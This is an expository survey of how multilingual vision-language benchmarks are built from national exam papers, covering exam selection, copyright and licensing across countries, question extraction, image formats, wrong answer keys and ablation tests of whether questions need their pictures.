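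Benchmark builders have mostly relied on translation. For *IrokoBench* (2024), translators put questions from five subjects into African languages: elementary mathematics, geography, microeconomics, international law and global facts. The builders chose these subjects because they considered them culturally neutral and easier to translate. They explain that African schools teach many of the other subjects only in English or French, which makes technical questions extremely difficult to translate. If a language has no settled word for a chemical process, the translator has to invent or borrow one, and a model may fail because it doesn't recognise the word.

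*Uhura* (2024) avoids much of this difficulty by using easier material. Part of it is science questions from English-language school exams for children aged about 8 to 13, translated into languages including Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. For questions with pictures, *M3Kang* (2026) provides mathematics problems in 108 languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu, although its main experiments cover only 16.

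Another option is an exam with almost no words. *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* (Huti, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) uses 701 questions from two exams for children at the end of primary school. One is the non-verbal reasoning paper of Zambia's primary leaving exam, and the other is the entrance test for a network of Indian state boarding schools. The children complete patterns, match shapes or find the odd one out. The questions need very little translation, but for the same reason they show almost nothing about how well a model reads a Zambian language.

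Nigerian science papers in English are also native exam questions, because Nigerian pupils take them in English. They are the right test for a company that wants to help those pupils revise. A team that wants to test Hausa needs a combination, such as native papers in Hausa language and literature plus translated questions in elementary science and mathematics. It should report results for the two parts separately, because only the first is native.

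### A checklist for choosing exams

Few exams meet every requirement, so it helps to check each one before anyone starts extracting questions.

- The subjects should match across languages. Models do much better in the humanities than in science, and Lithuanian, whose Kaleidoscope questions are mostly from the humanities and social sciences, had the highest scores of all 18 languages. A project with an open call should name the subjects in its guidelines.
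- The level should be on record, including the candidates' age or qualification and whether the exam certifies people or selects a few of them. Some exams also show the difficulty of single questions. Dang and colleagues report that neighbouring questions in Vietnam's national papers are of similar difficulty, which let them match 210 picture questions with 210 text-only ones.
- The country should be on record as well as the language, above all for law and driving.
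- The exam authority should have published an answer key. Huti and colleagues had keys for only some of their papers, so three people answered every question independently. They dropped 34 questions without a majority answer and ten with faulty images or presentation. This works for primary-school puzzles, but for a medical exam the markers would have to be doctors.
- The year should be on record, because laws and traffic rules change and an older paper has had more time to get into a model's training data. Huti and colleagues list the years of all their papers, which run from 2014 to 2024. Kaleidoscope's published list of data fields includes the source, level and licence but not the year.
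- Human results should be available, preferably for the same questions. A pass mark is the next best thing. Huti and colleagues had neither, so they used the share of questions on which their three adult markers agreed, 94%, as the minimum for classroom use. That figure leaves out the 34 questions they had dropped for lack of a majority, and with those included it would be about 90%.
- The publisher's terms should allow researchers to share the questions.

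If the test is for a single country, human results or a pass mark matter most, and other countries need not examine the same subjects. For a comparison between languages, matched subjects and levels matter most, and human results help to show how hard each exam is. INCLUDE-2.0 labels every question by subject and by the kind of local knowledge it needs, and provides English translations, but Romanou and colleagues ask users not to compare a model's knowledge across languages or countries because the exams, subjects and difficulty differ.

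## Copyright and licences for exam questions

An exam paper that anyone can download may still be under copyright. Copyright law treats copying exam papers, testing models on them and publishing the questions as different acts. University researchers can usually copy papers and test models on them, because many countries make an exception for research. Publishing the questions normally requires a licence, which is the owner's standing permission to reuse a work on certain conditions, unless the law leaves exam papers unprotected.

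### Who owns an exam question

In countries whose copyright law derives from Britain's, the starting point is still a 1916 English case, University of London Press v University Tutorial Press. The Tutorial Press, a publisher of study guides, had reprinted some of the University of London's entrance papers with answers. The judge held that the papers were original literary works, since a text needs no literary merit to qualify as long as its author did not copy it. His rough test was that "what is worth copying is prima facie worth protecting". He also rejected the defence that the reprint was fair because students would use it for private study.

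The examiners weren't employees of the university, so they first owned the copyright in the papers they wrote, and the university's claim depended on its agreement with them. Modern exam boards usually settle this in their contracts, but a small professional body may not have done so. A benchmark builder who asks a board for permission should also ask whether the board owns the questions.

An Indian high court treated a school board's exam papers as literary works in the 1960s, and South Korea's Supreme Court held in 1997 that university entrance questions can have copyright. A one-line arithmetic question may involve too few choices by its author to qualify, but a bank of several thousand questions will contain many that do.

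The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets each country decide whether to protect official texts of a legislative, administrative or legal nature. Many countries leave laws and court judgments unprotected, but few mention exams. Taiwan is the clearest exception. Article 9 of its Copyright Act excludes from copyright the questions, including spare ones, of exams that the state holds under laws or regulations. This clearly covers civil-service papers but not a cram school's mock exams, because no law provides for them.

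Article 9 of Taiwan's Copyright Act applies only in Taiwan. Copyright is territorial, so a court generally applies the law of the country where somebody copies or publishes the work. A court in another country could protect a Taiwanese exam question like any other text, and people in other countries can download a dataset posted online.

### Copying papers and testing models

Article 3 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis that produces information) if they have lawful access to the works. A website's terms of use cannot override this right. Article 4 gives a similar right to everyone, including companies, but owners can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on their site.

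Running an exam may not count as text and data mining, since the purpose is to learn about the model, not the questions. In September 2024, however, a Hamburg court read the research exception fairly generously in a case about LAION, a German non-profit that publishes lists of links to images. LAION had downloaded a photographer's picture to check whether it matched its caption, and the court held that the exception covered this copy. Checking exam pictures against their questions is similar work. The ruling covered only the copying, since LAION publishes links and not the pictures.

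British law allows copying for computational analysis if the research is non-commercial, but the researcher may not pass the copy to anyone else without the owner's permission. This could be a problem when testing commercial models such as GPT or Gemini, because the researcher sends a copy of each question to the company that runs the model. The legal risk for ordinary exam questions is probably small, but a team can reduce it by choosing a service that doesn't keep its inputs.

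Japan's exception is wider. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows any use whose purpose is not for someone to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The article lists data analysis and technical testing as examples, so running a model on an exam fits the exception well, though publishing a dataset that pupils could use for revision fits much less well. In the United States, courts decide case by case whether a use is fair.

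None of these rules gives a general right to republish. German law comes closer than most, as it lets non-commercial researchers share parts of a work, and short works in full, with a limited circle of people to use in their own research. That could cover sending an exam bank to a partner laboratory, but not posting it on a public download page.

### What EuraGovExam's sources allow

Kim and colleagues took the civil-service questions in EuraGovExam only from government portals and official agencies, and they set out the terms for each of the five regions. Few comparable projects give this much detail.

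| Region | Source | Terms that Kim and colleagues cite | Main point to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | National Personnel Authority | Public Data License 1.0 | Passages and pictures from other owners |
| Taiwan | Ministry of Examination | Open Government Data License 1.0 | Attribution and the licence's exceptions |
| European Union | European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO) | CC BY 4.0 | Third-party material |
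| India | Union Public Service Commission (UPSC) | No named licence | Whether republication needs permission |
| South Korea | Several agencies | Korea Open Government License, where confirmed | Which of its types applies |

**Japan.** The Digital Agency's *Public Data License v1.0* is the Japanese government's standard licence for content on its websites. It allows copying, adaptation and publication, including commercially, if users cite the source. The model citation in the agency's *Copyright Policy* gives the website's name, the page's address, and the licence with its address. Users who edit the content must state that they have done so. They also may not present the edited version as the government's work, according to the licence's Japanese edition, *公共データ利用規約 第1.0版 (PDL 1.0)* (2025).

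Cutting an exam paper into single questions and adding subject labels probably counts as editing, so a careful team would state that it created each Japanese item by editing a National Personnel Authority exam paper. This statement is easy to write for Kim and colleagues, who left the wording and layout of the questions unchanged. A team that retypes or translates questions has more changes to declare.

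The open licence allows redistribution and modification with attribution. Article 9 already leaves the questions unprotected in Taiwan, but the licence applies worldwide, so it permits reuse in countries that would otherwise protect the papers.

**European Union.** EPSO doesn't usually disclose the exams it gives, so Kim and colleagues used its official sample questions. The EU's websites generally offer their content under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows sharing and adaptation, including commercially, if the user gives credit and indicates changes. The licence doesn't cover material that belongs to third parties, which may require separate permission.

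Kim and colleagues say they cut the original pages of India's Union Public Service Commission (UPSC) exams into questions "without content modification", which describes how they handled the papers but doesn't establish permission to reuse them. Indian government websites commonly allow free reproduction if it is accurate and names the source, but some ask for prior permission. A dataset builder should read the commission's current policy and write to the commission, since a rule meant for quoting a web page may not cover a downloadable dataset. Permission matters here because Indian questions make up 12.7% of EuraGovExam.

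**South Korea.** Exam papers are subject to the policies of the bodies that set and publish them, and Kim and colleagues use the Korea Open Government License only where they could confirm that it applied. All four types of this licence require attribution, but one also forbids commercial use, another forbids changes, and the strictest forbids both. A dataset's records therefore need to include the licence type as well as its name.

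Licence terms are easier to confirm when exam papers come from the body that issued them. *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* (2025) presents a text benchmark of 2,822 questions from Korea's licensing exams for 14 professions. Its questions came directly from the official source for each profession, while those in the earlier KMMLU came from crawled websites.

A licence that forbids changes also restricts publishing translations, because a translation is an adaptation. Under such a licence, a team could publish the original Korean questions but would need separate permission to publish an English version.

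Kim and colleagues say the whole dataset is intended mainly for non-commercial research, and they ask anyone with other plans to check the local rules. This is a cautious way to handle a mixture of terms, and it is stricter than the Japanese, Taiwanese and EU licences require. A separate licence label on each question would help a company that wanted only the questions under those licences.

### Exam boards that sell or restrict their papers

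Other exam authorities sell their past papers. The West African Examinations Council (WAEC), which sets school-leaving exams in Nigeria, Ghana and three other countries, claims copyright in its papers and sells collections of them. Its Nigerian office runs a website where pupils can read many past questions for free. Researchers can probably test a model on some of these questions, but free access doesn't give them the right to put the questions in a public dataset. A company that wants to use WAEC's science papers in a revision app would probably have to negotiate a licence.

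Cambridge International, a British exam board that operates in many countries, lets its registered schools copy past papers for internal use, except for the parts that belong to third parties. Official driving questions are not free everywhere. Vietnam's ministry makes its whole question bank public, but Britain's driving agency licenses its theory-test revision questions to publishers and app makers.

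### Pictures and passages that belong to others

A test for VLMs needs questions with pictures, but the exam board often doesn't own the copyright to the pictures. A geography paper may contain a newspaper's map, and a history paper may contain a cartoon. Reading passages in language exams come from published books and articles.

Examiners can often use published works in their questions without asking permission. Article 36 of Japan's Copyright Act, for example, lets them reproduce published works as exam questions, though they must compensate the owner if the exam is run for profit. The exception exists because asking an author in advance could reveal the question. That reason no longer applies once the exam is over.

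The institute that sets South Korea's national university entrance exam posted past papers on its website, including literary works by writers who had not agreed to it. In July 2024, the country's Supreme Court held that the copyright exception for exams did not cover the posting. A benchmark builder who copies such papers from the institute's website can therefore also infringe the writers' rights.

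Some exam boards remove copyrighted material before they publish a paper. AQA, a large English exam board, leaves gaps in some online papers, with a note that it cannot reproduce a figure or source for copyright reasons. A team that collects such a paper gets a question that nobody can answer without the missing material, and it shouldn't fill the gap from an unofficial copy.

Under Japan's licence, anyone who reuses government content must get the consent of any third-party rights holders unless the site states that the rights have been cleared. The Digital Agency warns that the content may not clearly show which parts belong to someone else. *Copyright Information*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, notes that some uses need no consent, including quotation that the Copyright Act permits. The quotation exception would cover a sample question discussed in a research paper much more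 easily than a dataset of thousands of questions.

Kaleidoscope's image types give a rough idea of how much of an exam bank this affects. Of its 11,457 image questions, Salazar and colleagues classed 631 as photographs and 392 as maps, together about 9%. Figures and diagrams make up 73%. Examiners probably drew many of these themselves, such as geometric shapes and circuits, though they can also take diagrams from textbooks. If the proportions hold elsewhere, a team could withhold every doubtful photograph and map and keep most of its questions. However, the remaining questions would lean further towards mathematics and science and would be a weaker test of how models handle photographs.

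### Personal data on exam papers

Scanned papers can carry candidate numbers, names or handwriting. Kim and colleagues had annotators remove such marks by hand, and did not collect candidates' answers or scores. Photographs of recognisable people also need care, because portrait rights and data-protection law apply separately from copyright, and the photographer's permission does not establish that the person pictured agreed.

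Candidates' results are the most sensitive data an exam produces. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark*, the Japanese benchmark with data on pupils' answers, uses only published aggregate figures, such as the share of pupils who gave each type of answer. Japan's education ministry lends more detailed results to researchers under formal rules. A project that needs this detail can borrow the data under those rules and publish only aggregate figures.

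### What published datasets say about rights

Salazar and colleagues gave priority to sources that permit redistribution and academic use, and filtered out sources with restrictive terms. Two annotators checked each exam's distribution licence. The team also recorded a licence for each question, but the instructions for this field allow the entry "Unknown" where a source states no licence.

These two rules don't fit together well. If a source has no stated licence, its owner hasn't given permission and, under most copyright laws, keeps all rights. A filter that removes only sources with restrictive terms therefore lets through exam papers with no stated licence. Some "Unknown" entries may be harmless, for instance where a law leaves official papers unprotected, but a user can't tell these from the others. The field is still useful because a cautious user can leave those questions out.

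ViExam has less documentation. Dang and colleagues took its school exam papers from Vietnamese educational websites. The project page links to the code and data but lists no licence. Their laboratory at KAIST, a South Korean university, calls ViExam an "open benchmark and resource", but that description doesn't establish what reuse is permitted.

A website that hosts a ministry's exam paper usually has no right to license it, so the site's terms of use don't establish whether the paper may be reused. Permission would have to come from the ministry or provincial education department that set the paper, or from Vietnamese law. That law excludes administrative documents from copyright protection, but it is unclear whether an exam paper counts as one.

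Dataset builders can only license what they own or have permission to pass on. They own their labels, translations and selection of questions, but usually not the questions themselves. *EusExams*, a set of Basque and Spanish exam questions from HiTZ, a language-technology centre in the Basque Country, has a CC BY-SA 4.0 licence, which allows reuse with credit if adapted versions carry the same licence. A user who needs to be certain that the questions can be reused still has to ask what the exam authorities agreed to.

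The CC BY notice on the first page of the EuraGovExam paper covers the paper, while the questions remain under the terms of the five regions they come from. Kaleidoscope's licence statement describes how the team chose its sources but does not name a licence for the whole collection.

Some dataset licences limit what people may do with the contents. Vytautas Magnus University's *NewGenLTU openRAIL-D license*, written for Lithuanian datasets from a publicly funded programme, is meant to stop people from using a dataset to recreate the copyrighted works in it. A similar condition could reassure an exam board that worries about losing sales of its past papers, but it can't replace the board's permission.

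### A procedure for builders

1. Record the rights for each question when collecting it. The record should include the address of the official paper, the download date, the exact licence and version, and any credits for pictures or passages. Save a copy of the terms too, because websites change them. If the licence is unknown, treat the question as one that the project may not republish until somebody has found out.

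2. Ask the exam board in writing. The request should name the papers and say whether the project will publish page images, retyped text or translations, and whether companies may use them. It should also ask which parts belong to others. A board that refuses a public release may still agree to let researchers use the papers privately, and no reply doesn't count as a yes.

3. Publish only the questions with clear rights in full. For the others, the project can release its own labels along with a link to the official paper, the page and the question number, so that other teams can rebuild the item from the original. The links should go to the authority's own site, since under EU case law a link to an unauthorised copy can itself infringe copyright. If only the picture is in doubt, the project can withhold that and publish the text.

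4. Keep a private copy of the withheld questions where the law or the board allows it, and run other people's models on them on request. This also helps to keep the questions out of training data.

5. Put a licence label on every question, and a separate licence on the project's own labels and code. Users can then select the questions that suit their purpose, and the strictest source doesn't decide the terms for the whole collection.

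6. Give a contact address for removal requests and act on them. MMMU's dataset page, for example, invites owners to report material that may breach their rights and promises to remove it after checking. Each removal should lead to a new version number, and the project should recalculate earlier models' scores on the questions that remain, so that old and new results stay comparable.

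## Turning exam papers into test questions

Most exam papers come as PDF files of whole pages. To make a test from them, a team has to split the pages into single questions, keep each question with its picture and answer options, attach the correct answer and check the result. Kaleidoscope, ViExam and EuraGovExam each did this differently, so they probably contain different kinds of mistakes.

### Three ways to cut up a paper

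Some PDFs store their text as characters, which a program called a parser can copy out. Others are scans, which need optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of letters into text. On exam papers, both methods can scramble formulas, run two columns of text together, or attach a diagram to the wrong question.

For Kaleidoscope, Salazar and colleagues converted exam papers mostly with software and had people correct the results. They used PDF and web parsers where the text was readable. For the rest, they used GPT-4o and OCR services such as Mathpix, which is good at formulas. This step sometimes matched pictures with the wrong text, so they used fixed rules and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to reassemble each question with its options. People checked that every picture belonged to its question and that the formulas were right. A script then searched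 for duplicates and formatting errors, and two more people reviewed the files before they went into the collection.

This suits a project with contributors in 20 countries, since every exam ends up in the same format. The main risk is that a language model repairing a garbled sentence can produce a fluent one that the examiner never wrote. A reviewer will only notice by comparing it with the original exam paper. The risk is probably highest in languages such as Nepali and Telugu, for which text recognition tends to be weaker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took the finished test, so any misreading that the reviewers missed could slightly favour the model that made it. A team can avoid this bias by preparing the questions with models it doesn't plan to test.

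Dang and colleagues used text recognition only to find where each question starts. They converted each page of the Vietnamese school papers to an image and ran Tesseract, a free OCR program, to locate the marker "Câu" ("question"). Errors elsewhere on the page hardly mattered, because the models would later see the question as an image and not as recognised text.

Dang and colleagues then used three kinds of image processing to separate the questions with pictures from the text-only ones. Their program traced the outlines of shapes on the page, called contours, and looked for non-text shapes above a minimum area. It used each shape's proportions to rule out lines of text, which form long, flat rectangles. It also applied morphological operations, which thicken or thin the marks on a page, so that the separate strokes of a diagram could join into one large shape. Three Vietnamese speakers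 from the team then accepted or rejected each remaining question in a web tool.

The reviewers could remove text-only questions that the program had kept by mistake, but they never saw the questions it had discarded. The program could therefore drop a question with a very small drawing, or with a table that looks like ordinary text, without anyone noticing. This would not make the remaining questions wrong, but it could bias the collection towards large pictures. A team using this method could check a few complete papers by hand and count the picture questions its program missed.

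Trained annotators cropped every EuraGovExam question by hand, without text recognition. Kim and colleagues were concerned that recognition errors would change the meaning of a question, and that tables, columns, special characters and words in a second language would be lost. Some Japanese papers, for example, have vertical text with small phonetic characters beside it. Each crop then went through a two-stage review to check that the answer label was consistent, nothing was cut off and the image was sharp enough to read. Annotators cropped the failures again or dropped them.

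At one or two minutes per question, cropping 8,000 questions by hand takes between 130 and 270 hours. The cropped images also contain no searchable text, so anyone who wants to translate the questions or search for copies of them online still has to run text recognition.

| | Kaleidoscope | ViExam (school papers) | EuraGovExam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting up the paper | Parsers, OCR and language models | OCR finds where questions start, filters find pictures | People crop every question |
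| Human check | Picture links and formulas, then two final reviewers | Three native speakers accept or reject | Two-stage review of label, crop and sharpness |
| What the model receives | Text plus a separate picture | One image | One image |
| Most likely fault | Altered wording | Missing questions | Bad crops or labels |

For a single language, a sensible compromise is to let a program find the question numbers, as Dang and colleagues did, and have people correct the crops. This keeps the original wording and saves much of the labour. A project in many languages probably needs Kaleidoscope's method, but it should save an image of every original question so reviewers can check the text against it.

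### One image, or text and picture separately

EXAMS-V introduced the image-only format for multilingual exams in 2024. It has 20,932 questions in 11 languages and 20 school subjects, and each question is a single image containing the wording, the options and any figure. Only 5,086 of them, about 24%, include a figure, graph, table or scientific symbols, and the rest are images of text alone.

Several of EXAMS-V's creators worked at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI's *Testing the limits of vision language models* explains that exams are appealing because they test broad abilities, such as language understanding and knowledge of the world, in models much as they do in people. EXAMS-V also became the basis of a shared task, a competition in which research teams run their systems on the same questions. According to *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), the first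 edition used EXAMS-V, and the 2026 edition adds open-ended questions. With these questions, the language and format of an answer can also affect a system's score.

In the separate format, the model receives the wording as text and only the figure as an image. This measures how well it interprets the language and the figure. In the image-only format, it also has to read the script and follow the layout of the page, as it would if a pupil photographed a homework sheet. A model that can solve a physics problem given as text can still fail in this format because it can't read vertical Japanese text.

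The drawback of the image-only format is that a wrong answer doesn't show what went wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and their own analysis of ten wrong answers illustrates it. They attribute six of the ten to difficulties with the script or layout, but their table of the same cases labels only three as visual reading errors. The table classes two of the other three, a Japanese physics question and a Taiwanese administration question, purely as failures of reasoning. If the people who built the test can't classify its errors consistently, other users will find it hard too. A separate reading test helps, such as the one in which Dang and colleagues had models transcribe Vietnamese text.

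Separate files also make it easier to test whether a model can answer without the picture, because researchers can remove it with one line of code. In an image-only test, they have to blank out the figure first. Dang and colleagues' program already looks for the regions of a page that contain pictures, so a similar program could do this automatically.

The best solution is to store both a crop of the original question and a checked transcription of its text, and to test models on each. The gap between the two scores shows how much a model's score drops when it has to read the page. MMMU-Pro, the harder version of MMMU, offers both formats in English. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, giving models the recognised text alongside the image.

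### What to record about each question

One of Salazar and colleagues' published examples is a Spanish medical question. It shows an image from a patient with a movement disorder in the legs and asks which statement is incorrect:

- A: Doctors should look for a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal.
- B: The condition is sometimes associated with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain.
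- C: Patients lose their sense of touch and vibration but can still feel pain and temperature.
- D: The condition can follow an injury or infection.

The statements point to syringomyelia, a cavity in the spinal cord. It typically damages the sense of pain and temperature but spares touch, so the incorrect statement is C. The table shows how Kaleidoscope's data fields apply to this question.

| Field | Content for the Spanish question |
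|---|---|
| language | "es", the code for Spanish |
| country, contributor_country | Where the exam comes from, and where the person who supplied it lives |
| file_name, source, license | The original file, its web address or reference, and its terms of use |
| level | The level of the exam, for example professional licensing |
| category_en, category_source_lang | The subject in English and in Spanish ("Medicine", "Medicina") |
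| original_question_num | The question's number in the exam paper |
| question, options | The Spanish wording and the list of four statements |
| answer | 2, because the count starts at zero and C is the third option |
| question_image | The medical image |
| image_information | "essential" or "useful" |
| image_type | One of eight types, such as figure or photograph |

The answer field counts options from zero, so the 2 means the third option, C. Anyone who reads it as the second option will mark B as correct and make the same mistake on the rest of the questions in the file. The original question number lets a reviewer find the question in the official key.

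Deciding whether an image is "essential" or "useful" is also harder than it looks. The Spanish question refers to the image, but a doctor could answer it without seeing it, because A, B and D all fit syringomyelia and C states the opposite of its best-known symptom. "Useful" is therefore the better label. In another published example, in English, candidates must match two groups of terms about how species interact. The options are only codes such as "P-III, Q-II", and the terms appear only in the image, so the image is essential even though it is just a table of words.

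A team should record the exam year, which is missing from Kaleidoscope's list, along with the version of the paper and whether the answer key was provisional or final. The last two help when someone later doubts an answer.

### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark can contain wrong answers even if the examiners made no mistakes. Some authorities print a paper in several versions with the questions in different orders, and a team can match one version with the key for another. The body that runs JEE Main in India publishes a provisional key, hears objections from candidates and then issues a final key, so a team that uses the provisional key may copy answers that were later corrected. Somebody copying a key by hand can slip by one line, which makes most of the answers after that point wrong.

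Wrong answer keys matter most when models are strong. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 97%. The three best models on EuraGovExam scored 87.0%, 85.8% and 84.3%, so a few per cent of wrong keys could change their ranking if the errors affected some models more than others.

To find faults, Salazar and colleagues flagged a question for manual review if models gave ambiguous answers or none, or if every model got it wrong. When reviewers found a missing picture or an incorrect label, they reviewed the whole exam, which makes sense because a shifted key or a faulty scan usually affects neighbouring questions too.

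This check probably misses most wrong keys, because weak models guess. If the key is B but the right answer is D, the strong models will answer D, but a model guessing among four options will pick B about a quarter of the time, and then the question no longer counts as missed by all. Six of the 11 models in the Kaleidoscope study scored below 37% on questions with pictures, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If all six guessed independently, the chance that none of them picked the wrong key would be 0.75 to the power of 6, or 18%, so about four out of five wrong keys would escape review. The true share is probably lower because models tend to make similar mistakes, but it would be better to ignore the weak models and flag every question on which the best models agree on an answer that differs from the key.

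Checking only the questions that models get wrong also introduces a bias, because it can find a wrong answer key that lowers scores but not one that matches a common mistake. To find both, people have to check a random sample. Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) did this for the translations and diagram descriptions in *ChitraMiti*, a set of 12,874 geometry problems in Bengali. Three bilingual annotators with a background in mathematics education checked 200 items and found six that needed correction. That is 3%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.4%, or between 180 and 820 items in the whole set. The same procedure works for answer keys, provided the checkers solve each question before they see the official answer.

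### The 50 questions that every model missed

Kim and colleagues tested 28 models on EuraGovExam, and no model correctly answered 50 of the roughly 8,000 questions. Thirty of those 50 were Indian, although Indian questions make up only 12.7% of the benchmark. The share of questions that every model got wrong was 2.9% for India and 0.3% for the rest. South Korea had eight such questions, Japan and the EU six each, and Taiwan none.

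Kim and colleagues treat these questions as truly difficult, whereas Salazar and colleagues would have reviewed them as possibly faulty. Kim and colleagues found three features that tended to occur together in the questions: non-Latin characters inside mathematical expressions, dense material such as nested tables with small print, and specialist notation such as circuit diagrams. They conclude that the Indian questions combine problems of reading, subject knowledge and local knowledge that even the best models can't handle.

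This may be right, but the published data fit the other explanation about as well. Nested tables and small print make a question hard for a model to read, but also hard for a person to crop and label correctly. Kim and colleagues don't report how often these features occur in questions the models answered correctly, so it isn't clear that the features explain the failures. They checked the answer labels for consistency while building the dataset, but they don't report rechecking the 50 keys after seeing the results.

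A faulty batch of questions would also be concentrated in one country. India's Union Public Service Commission, the source of the Indian questions, prints its preliminary civil-service paper in several series, each with its own question order and key. If someone matched even one paper with the key for another series, a cluster of Indian questions would have wrong answers. The best models' lower scores on Indian questions don't help distinguish these explanations, because harder questions and wrong keys would both lower them. Kim and colleagues break the 50 questions down by country and by subject, but a breakdown by exam paper would be more useful here.

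Difficulty alone does not explain why all 28 models missed the same 50 questions. If a question is so hard that the models all guess independently, the chance that every one of them misses it is about 1 in 2,000, given an average chance level of 23.7%. Six of the models scored below the chance level, probably because they often gave no usable answer, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 1 in 900. Even if the models had guessed on all 8,000 questions, only about nine would have been missed by every model. Something must therefore have steered the models away from the keyed answer on most of the 50 questions. It could be a tempting wrong option, an image that they all misread in the same way, or a wrong key.

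The models' choices would help tell these apart. If the best models chose different wrong options, the question is probably hard. If most of them chose the same option, either the question contains a trap or the key is wrong, and a person has to solve it to find out which. Kim and colleagues have released the models' outputs, so anyone can compare the choices. Solving the questions would take Indian teachers or examiners a few days at most, since there are only 50. The results would barely change the overall scores, but they would show whether the claim about questions that no model can solve is right.

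Whether it is practical to review every question that all the models miss also depends on how strong the models are. Reza and colleagues also collected 500 geometry problems from Bangladeshi school textbooks, and all five of their models missed the same 325 (65%). They attribute this to the problems' difficulty, which is plausible given that the best model scored 35.0% from the diagram and question. But a list of nearly two thirds of the questions doesn't help find the few whose listed answers are wrong.

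### Do the questions need their pictures?

Some exam collections have surprisingly few questions that test how models use pictures. M3Exam has 1,817 Vietnamese questions, but Dang and colleagues found that only 116 of them, about 6%, contain real visual elements such as charts, tables or diagrams. The rest are screenshots of text-only questions. With 116 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so we can learn very little from M3Exam about how well models handle Vietnamese diagrams.

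The number of picture questions in a test depends on what counts as a picture. Of Kaleidoscope's 11,457 picture questions, 257 have an image that is mainly text, and another 487 have an image of a formula. In one Bengali example, the image is a single sentence giving an angle and two equal sides of a triangle. A candidate can't answer without the image, but the question tests reading more than understanding of a picture. The four best models scored 85% to 86% on text images and 44% to 51% on figures, so including many text images in an average would make the models look better at interpreting pictures than they are.

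**Removing or swapping the picture.** A count of picture questions also doesn't show whether a model needs the pictures to answer them. Salazar and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, Kaleidoscope's picture questions with their original pictures, with no pictures, and with randomly assigned pictures.

| Input | Total accuracy | Format errors | Valid accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
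| Correct picture | 36.9% | 0.04% | 36.9% |
| No picture | 33.4% | 0.03% | 33.5% |
| Random picture | 32.6% | 3.12% | 33.5% |

The model did worse without the right picture, by several times the sampling error, so the pictures did help. It did only slightly worse with a random picture than with none, and that whole difference comes from format errors, which are replies without a readable answer. Several of these replies mentioned that the picture didn't match the question. With no picture, the model almost always answered anyway, and when asked to describe the missing image, it made up a description.

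More importantly, the model scored 33.4% without any picture, well above the 25% expected from chance. It would get that score by answering about 11% of the questions from the text alone and guessing the rest. With the correct pictures, the same calculation gives only 16%. So the text alone is enough to answer at least some of Kaleidoscope's picture questions, or to rule out some of their options.

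The model is too weak for the test to show how many questions need their pictures. If it can't interpret a circuit diagram, removing the diagram won't lower its score, even if the question is impossible without it. The 3.4-point drop therefore probably understates how much the pictures matter. However, a stronger model would know more and might answer more of the questions from the text alone. Salazar and colleagues ran the test only on this model. Gemini 1.5 Pro would have been more informative because it scored 55.0% on the same questions, so its score had much more room to fall.

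Reza and colleagues gave five models each of their Bengali geometry problems with the diagram, with the diagram and a written description of it, and with the description alone. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote the descriptions in Bengali, following a list of 15 features such as shapes, labelled points, angles and parallel lines. The researchers used 1,000 problems translated from English and the 500 textbook problems, which are native but don't come from exams. The table gives the results for the textbook problems.

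| Model | Diagram | Diagram and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 35.0% | 45.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 33.0% | 39.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.6% | 28.0% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.8% | 28.4% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8% | 21.6% | 22.0% |

Four of the five models did better with the description alone than with the diagram alone. Adding the diagram to the description made little difference. Reza and colleagues checked this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a preset margin, here five points either way. They report that the data ruled out a larger difference for all five models on both sets of problems.

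The evidence is stronger for the translated problems, where the effect of adding the diagram ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.5. On the textbook problems, the diagram helped four of the five models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 3.4 points, or 17 questions out of 500. Under the equivalence test's formula, a gap that large passes only if removing the diagram made about 20 right answers wrong and at most three wrong answers right. Such a one-sided change would be unusual, so textbook diagrams may well add a little that the descriptions lack. The test's five-point margin is also generous for scores between 20% and 45%.

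Even if the two conditions are equivalent, the problems may still need their diagrams. The description contains what is in the diagram and perhaps more, since the instructions for writing it asked for side lengths that are given or can be derived. The result shows that these models get at least as much from a good description as from the drawing. Testing whether the problems need a diagram at all would require giving the models the question with neither diagram nor description, which none of the three conditions does. That omission could matter for the textbook set, in which 181 of the 500 questions ask for definitions.

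The models' weak performance also limits this result. None of them scored above 46% in any condition, and they had to give a final answer within 64 tokens (pieces of words) without showing their reasoning. A model that reads diagrams well might notice details that the description leaves out.

Reza and colleagues also tested whether models check a description against the diagram. In 200 problems, they changed one spatial relation in the description, for example from perpendicular to parallel, but left the diagram unchanged. In one case, Gemma gave an angle as 0° because two lines were described as parallel, although the diagram clearly showed a right angle. Accuracy was 2.2 to 12.0 points lower than on the unaltered problems, but the comparison is rough because the unaltered score comes from all 1,000 problems, not just these 200. The smallest drop could be chance, but the larger ones suggest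 that models often rely on the text over the diagram.

Written descriptions of images don't always help models. Salazar and colleagues added captions by Gemini 1.5 Pro and text recognised by Tesseract to Kaleidoscope's pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score barely changed, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell by 0.9 points. On tables, Qwen's score fell by 6.3 points. Descriptions probably work better for geometry, because a short list of relations can capture most of a simple diagram, whereas a caption can easily scramble a table.

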